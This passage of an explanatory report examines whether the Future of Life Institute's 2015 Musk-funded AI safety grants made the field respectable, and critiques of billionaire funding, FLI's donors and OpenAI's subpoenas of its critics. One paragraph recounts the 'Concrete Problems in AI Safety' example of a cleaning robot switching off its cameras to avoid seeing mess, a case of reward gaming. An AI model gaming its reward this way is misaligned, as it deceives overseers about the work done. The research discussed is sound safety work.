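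Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about researchers who describe a project as AI safety and then "continue other work that the researchers would have carried out anyway". FLI had warned applicants against this. Such relabelling is a problem for the claim that the grants made AI safety respectable, because it increases the number of people working on "AI safety" without changing what any of them do. Researchers' willingness to adopt the label is arguably some evidence of respectability, but they can drop it when the grant ends.

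The competition also missed some of the researchers it most needed to win over. Open Philanthropy wrote in its account of the original grant that deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions a deep network. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy never learned why, but other applicants had told it that the long proposals and small budgets made it hardly worth applying. FLI's 15% limit on university overheads also confused some of them. Winners received their money as a series of one-year grants, which made planning and hiring harder.

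The best sign of wider acceptance came from government. The National Science Foundation, a main funder of American academic research, consulted Russell on a call for proposals, and he argued for wording like FLI's. But a programme director there had contacted him partly because of the January open letter, and Open Philanthropy did not know whether the grants had played any part. It also suspected, without specific evidence, that interest in the competition had encouraged a DARPA programme on AI that can explain its decisions. A firmer example is a workshop that Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford researcher, ran with FLI's support at a leading machine learning conference in 2016. Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped the field, although Steinhardt was also one of its advisers.

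### Other reasons the field grew

Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated how much organisations were spending to reduce the risk from superintelligence. He did not work for FLI, though Dewey and FLI co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna were among those who helped him. His figures for industry are rough, and he left out people doing relevant computer science for reasons other than reducing that risk.

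| Year | Estimated spending | Where the money or growth was |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Almost all at the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Growth at MIRI and the first company researchers |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | FLI's grants, Google DeepMind and possibly OpenAI |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | New university centres and perhaps more company hiring |

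Farquhar assumed that grantees spent none of their grants in 2015, because universities are slow to release money, and 37% in 2016. For the $6.7 million that FLI listed, 37% is about $2.5 million, or three-quarters of the increase in 2016. The grants' true share of the increase was probably lower, since some projects fell outside his definition. He also wrote that most of the money for technical safety research in universities came through FLI.

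These are large effects on spending for a single programme, but spending rises whenever a researcher uses a grant, whatever the researcher's colleagues think of the subject. Farquhar himself dated the field's growth from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He also warned of a "funding cliff" in 2018, when the academic grants would run out. A fully respectable field would have been less threatened by the end of one donor's programme.

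Companies were hiring safety researchers by then. Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, and several researchers left MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute for OpenAI and DeepMind. Because company salaries were much higher, this raised spending more than it raised the amount of research. Companies still employed very few safety researchers. Farquhar thought DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four working full-time at the end of 2016.

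In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which probably did more than any one grant to interest machine learning researchers in the subject. They argued that people could take accidents seriously without invoking superintelligence. They described five problems using an imaginary office-cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to take the quickest route, or switch off its own cameras if its reward depends on seeing no mess. They worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and chose problems that their colleagues could start testing at once. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes their list as commonly cited, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) still cites it, along with the Berkeley paper on cooperative learning and FLI's research priorities.

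"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was not fully independent of the grants, however. Two of its six authors, Christiano and Steinhardt, held FLI grants, and a third, Dario Amodei, had sat on the review panel. The paper also discusses the Berkeley game as one way to stop a machine doing unintended damage, but says that practical systems were a long way off.

Most of the other possible explanations have the same overlap. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates the launch of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI to 2016, when Open Philanthropy also made AI safety a focus. Russell, who led the centre, had won FLI's second-largest grant the year before. FLI itself ran the conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, where participants from universities and companies drew up 23 principles for AI, according to SuperSummary. The conference came too late to explain the growth of 2015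 and 2016.

The order of events suggests that Bostrom's book and the open letter first made AI safety discussable among AI researchers, and that *Concrete Problems* made it look like ordinary machine learning. The grants' most distinctive contribution was letting academics spend working time on it. This probably also helped its reputation, through people like Dietterich and events like Steinhardt's workshop, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that the money paid for research.

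### The comparison that would settle more

A better test would compare the teams just above the panel's cut-off with those just below it. The two groups should have had a similar interest in safety and proposed projects of similar quality. If the funded teams published much more on AI safety after their grants ended, the money is the likely reason. If the unfunded teams published just as much, the grants probably changed little for teams near the cut-off.

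FLI has the records for this comparison and showed Open Philanthropy the proposals and the panel's written reports. But neither has published the list of rejected applicants, and Open Philanthropy said it could not share their proposals. Funders usually keep rejections confidential, with good reason, because publicity could embarrass the applicants. Among the few details that did come out is that Amodei backed six second-round proposals that did not receive grants. At least four were rejected, and the other two were either rejected or withdrawn. Someone who knew the names could compare what those teams did next with what the four winning teams he backed did.

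Open Philanthropy could report only on the teams that won grants. Of the eight or so winners that had started below the cut-off, six seemed to be going fairly well after a year. This shows that the extra projects were reasonable, but without the same information about the teams that stayed below the cut-off, it shows little about what the money changed.

Even with the full list, comparing successful and rejected applicants would not settle whether the grants made AI safety respectable. If the programme raised the standing of the whole field, rejected applicants would also have found it easier to publish on safety, recruit students and apply elsewhere, so the gap between the two groups would understate the programme's effect. To measure a change in the field's reputation, someone would have had to ask AI researchers the 2016 survey's questions before January 2015.

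## The gift as evidence that billionaires fund AI safety

The claim that billionaires fund AI safety is literally true of the 2015 round, since the fortunes of Elon Musk and of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna paid for all the grants. But people who call AI safety a billionaires' project usually mean more. Some argue that rich donors decide which harms researchers study. Others treat the Future of Life Institute (FLI) as Musk's mouthpiece, or suspect that groups criticising OpenAI are working for its rival. Each argument needs its own evidence, and several of the best-known versions do not mention the 2015 gift.

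### Whether rich donors choose which harms get studied

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru made the argument about donors in a 2022 Wired essay, whose title accused effective altruism of pushing "a dangerous brand of 'AI safety'". She and the philosopher Émile Torres developed it in a 2024 paper on TESCREAL, their acronym for seven overlapping movements that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the people behind that drive use the language of safety to evade accountability, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded.

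The paper's evidence about money concerns a group of donors. Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, lists eight current or former billionaires who have together put tens of billions of dollars into these movements. Four of them have funded FLI's work or its grants: Musk, Moskovitz, FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency programmer Vitalik Buterin. A total that large almost certainly includes investments in companies that build AI. Musk's $10 million pledge, which Jaiswal does not mention, is tiny by comparison. The gift to FLI that DAIR highlights is a much larger one that Buterin made in 2021.

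Margaret Mitchell, who used to oversee ethical AI research at Google, made a similar complaint in March 2023. FLI had just published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. The letter cited a paper on the dangers of large language models that Mitchell had written with Gebru and others. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell objected that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI". She added: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She was talking about FLI's priorities in 2023, and the article doesn't mention the 2015 grants.

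Two academic works cite the gift. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, objects that researchers treat superintelligence as the technical problem of making a machine pursue its programmer's goals, and leave aside the economy in which companies are building it. Pueyo supposes that the technical problem has been solved. Firms that keep more of their earnings would still grow faster and displace the others, so competition would favour those that pay out least in wages, taxes and, eventually, dividends. Even the owners of capital would then lose, although the machines were working as intended.

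A chronology attached to the paper lists Musk's gift, with the word "donation" in quotation marks. According to a footnote, some people saw the gift as a "pre-emptive strike against negative public opinion", which might otherwise hold back a profitable industry. The footnote cites a Forbes article published on the day of the pledge. This explanation of Musk's motive is weak, because he had spent the previous months making public opinion about AI more negative.

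Pueyo's larger point about framing is harder to dismiss. The 2015 round did extend to economics. It funded Michael Wellman, who had co-written a review that Pueyo quotes, on building machines that behave like the perfectly rational agents of economic theory. But FLI paid Wellman to study how AI might threaten the financial system, whereas Pueyo was asking whether a market economy would misdirect even a well-behaved AI, an awkward question for a programme meant to make AI "robust and beneficial".

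The other work is a handbook chapter by Campos and Schiff, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. They call 2015 a turning point and begin their account of it with Musk's gift to FLI. They say his money and the founding of OpenAI dwarfed all earlier giving in the field. They exaggerate the OpenAI funding, writing that Musk and other donors gave OpenAI $1 billion, when Musk gave about $38 million. But the comparison holds for Musk's FLI pledge alone, which was more than five times what Farquhar estimated the whole field had spent in 2014.

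Campos and Schiff's history partly weakens the charge against the gift. Before 2015 the field relied on a small circle around MIRI, and they describe the new donors of 2015 as less tied to that circle. They see a donor's views shaping the field much more clearly in Open Philanthropy's later giving. By 2023 it had granted about $330 million for training, fellowships, conferences and new organisations, which they write let it express "its strategic preferences and ideology". AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) uses a similar figure, $336 million, to argue that funding has put superintelligence ahead of questions such as democratic governance.

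One reply is that the 2015 grants covered a broad range of subjects, from autonomous weapons to lost jobs, and that outside experts chose the winners. The only one of Musk's conditions known to have affected the awards concerned how fast FLI could spend the money. *AI Safety for Everyone* gives a similar reply for the whole field. It surveyed the research literature and found such a wide range of work that it rejects equating AI safety with existential risk. The survey covers only published research, however, so it cannot show which projects went unfunded.

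Critics can answer that whoever writes the call for proposals sets the agenda before the panel reviews anything. Applicants wrote their proposals to fit FLI's call, which favoured research that would matter for far more capable AI. The panel could choose between studies of verification, but it could not fund a study of discriminatory policing software unless the call had led someone to propose one.

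This answer is right about which way the money flowed, but it does not show that the grants took anything away from research on present harms. Musk gave because he feared for the survival of civilisation, and nothing suggests he would otherwise have funded work on discrimination. The gift could still have drawn researchers' time and public attention towards the subjects it funded. Mitchell's real concern was attention, and FLI's 2023 letter, which made headlines around the world, is better evidence of such a shift than 37 mostly small grants.

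The Future of Life Institute (FLI) denies that the two concerns compete. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it called discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power deeply concerning, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. This fairly answers the charge that FLI ignores present harms, but it doesn't address who decides how much money each concern gets.

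Some people in the field concede that point. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes an institution to watch for signs that people are losing control of AI, and calls for about $50 million, mainly from philanthropists, to fund the institution's first two or three years. The paper acknowledges that these donors are "not democratically accountable" and are concentrated in the United States, and that their assumptions about AI could influence what the institution looks for. It still favors them over AI companies, which would be paying for their own monitoring.

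Governments are a third possibility. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis of the field's funding and publications, finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen national institutes entered what had been "a one-donor field". The one donor was presumably Open Philanthropy, not Musk. More public money would not satisfy every critic, because some object to a kind of influence that does not depend on safety grants. Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue of “Ideologies of AI”*, argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications.

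### Whether FLI speaks for Musk

In January 2023 the Swedish magazine Expo reported that FLI had promised $100,000 to a foundation set up by Nya Dagbladet, a far-right Swedish news site. Expo's headline called FLI an "Elon Musk-funded nonprofit", and Vice followed with "Elon Musk-Backed Non-Profit". Expo linked Musk to FLI by citing his role as an external adviser and the $4 million from his foundation that Fortune had reported. Expo's article does not mention the 2015 gift.

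The details of the case suggest that Musk was not involved. Tegmark signed the letter promising the money and sat on FLI's three-person grants team. The only link Expo found between Tegmark and the site was his brother, a journalist who had written for it. In its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023), FLI said the brother would have received nothing from the grant. It said it had turned the foundation down in November 2022, a month before reporters asked, after discovering that the site endorsed "ethnopluralism", a doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart. It also admitted that its first checks had been inadequate. FLI called the use of Musk's name in the headline unfair and said he had no part in its grant decisions, and Expo published nothing to suggest that he did.

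Musk's name came up again two months later in coverage of the letter calling for a pause. Reuters first described FLI as "primarily funded by the Musk Foundation", then corrected this to say that the foundation was a major donor, not the primary one. The copy of the story in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), still has the original wording. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Musk Foundation gave €3,531,696 in 2021 and called it FLI's "largest listed donor".

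The amount is exact to the euro, so it probably comes from the EU's Transparency Register, where FLI and other organisations that lobby in Brussels disclose their funding. It was worth about $4.2 million, so it is most likely the payment Fortune had reported. In the same year Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency reportedly worth $665.8 million. The phrase "largest listed donor" therefore gave readers a badly mistaken idea of FLI's finances, though it may have been accurate for the register's list.

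| Amount | What it was |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Musk's pledge, 2015 |
| About $4.2 million | The Musk Foundation's payment, 2021 |
| $665.8 million | The reported value of Buterin's gift, 2021 |
| $46.2 million | FLI's spending in 2025 |

Buterin's gift was more than 66 times the size of Musk's pledge. At the Future of Life Institute's 2025 rate of spending, Musk's pledge would last less than three months. FLI now describes Buterin as its "largest donor by far" and says he has no role in its decisions. It also refuses money from large technology companies and from any company trying to build AGI, and names Musk's SpaceXAI as an example. As worded, the rule applies to companies, so it might not stop Musk or his foundation from giving again. But FLI is unlikely to be Musk's mouthpiece when it publicly refuses his company's money.

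The pause letter also gives little support to the idea. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), its staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, and the other signatories first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting it. Both statements come from FLI, but they are consistent with Russell's long-standing role as an adviser to FLI. Musk's signature mostly brought the letter publicity, with the drawback that headlines called it "Musk-backed".

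FLI still depends on the very rich, with Buterin in place of Musk. The Future of Life Institute says it has received more than 1,800 donations, but one was so large that the count is a poor measure of how broad its support is. In 2025 it did little fundraising and covered its deficit from funds that serve as an endowment, part of which came from Buterin. It spent $26.7 million that year on grants to other charities, so his money probably supports many organisations that have never dealt with him.

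FLI presents the endowment as a guarantee of independence, and it probably is one against pressure from donors, because Buterin attached no conditions and FLI cannot easily lose money it already has. But the endowment could also keep FLI going for years without it having to persuade any new donor that its work is worthwhile. A board of five controls FLI, and one member, Tallinn, is a past donor. FLI says he takes part in decisions under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors.

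FLI also has support from people who are not rich. By September 2026 more than a million people had signed its declaration calling for AI that serves people instead of replacing them, and the American Federation of Teachers was among the organisations backing it. This support makes it harder to dismiss FLI's positions as the private opinions of its donors, but the signatories do not choose the board or approve the budget.

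### Whether OpenAI's critics are Musk's proxies

When the pause letter appeared, some people suspected that Musk was using it to slow down a competitor. They had reason to, since he had helped found OpenAI, left it on poor terms in 2018, and registered his own AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter. Tegmark told Reuters that the idea was "quite hilarious" and that the letter was "not about one company". A pause on everything more powerful than GPT-4 would also have applied to Google and xAI, though xAI had barely started and had less to lose from it than OpenAI did.

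People suspected that Musk's warnings served his own interests long before xAI existed, and one defence of him relies on the 2015 gift. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) considers the charge that people like Musk raise the alarm about AI to win a technological race or to sell products. It replies that Musk gave his $10 million two years before anyone made that argument, "so the conspiracy ultimately falls flat". If Pueyo reports the Forbes article correctly, a version of the charge was in print on the day of the pledge, so the dates are wrong. The reasoning is also weak, because a donor can act from self-interest before anyone accuses him of it.

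A better defence of the gift is that Musk made it eleven months before he helped found OpenAI, so he cannot have been paying FLI to attack that organisation. The programme even helped OpenAI a little. Campos and Schiff recount that Paul Christiano, who won one of the 2015 grants, and Dario Amodei, who sat on the review panel, each went on to lead OpenAI's safety team.

Musk gave OpenAI almost four times what he had pledged to FLI, so more of his charitable money went to an organisation building advanced AI than to FLI's research on making it safe. He may have seen no contradiction, since OpenAI was then a non-profit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. Peter Thiel also funded both kinds of work. He was MIRI's lead donor and the first investor in DeepMind, whose founders met him through MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to Campos and Schiff. Jaiswal summarises Gebru and Torres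 as arguing that promises of an AI utopia and warnings of an AI apocalypse are two sides of the same coin. The funding history gives that view some support, although it cannot show that the warnings were insincere.

Musk's conflict of interest became much greater in 2023, once he owned xAI, a competitor of OpenAI. From then on, anything he said in favour of restraining OpenAI could also help xAI, whatever he believed. That is a good reason to be cautious about his later statements and lawsuits, but it has little bearing on the 37 teams that FLI chose in 2015.

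OpenAI pursued the suspicion in 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit in which Musk accused it of abandoning its non-profit mission. It subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including FLI, to find out who funded them and whether they had dealings with Musk. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation, said OpenAI had also demanded his private messages about a California AI safety bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case, and that OpenAI was entitled to ask whether a competitor was behind it.

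Encode and another recipient, the Midas Project, denied taking any money from Musk. It was reasonable for Kwon to ask about the funding of a group that had intervened in the lawsuit. The demand for messages about a state bill is much harder to justify on that ground, and it was likely to frighten small organisations with few lawyers. Agreeing with Musk about OpenAI's plans is poor evidence of working for him, since people with no stake in a rival company had their own reasons to object. The case went to trial in April 2026 and ended in May with a verdict for OpenAI. The case concerned OpenAI's conduct towards Musk, so the verdict does not show that OpenAI's other critics were acting for him.

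Unlike Encode, FLI had taken Musk's money. But the known gifts were a pledge made before OpenAI existed and a payment in 2021, two years before the pause letter. By then, Buterin's gift had made FLI far less dependent on Musk than it had been in 2015.
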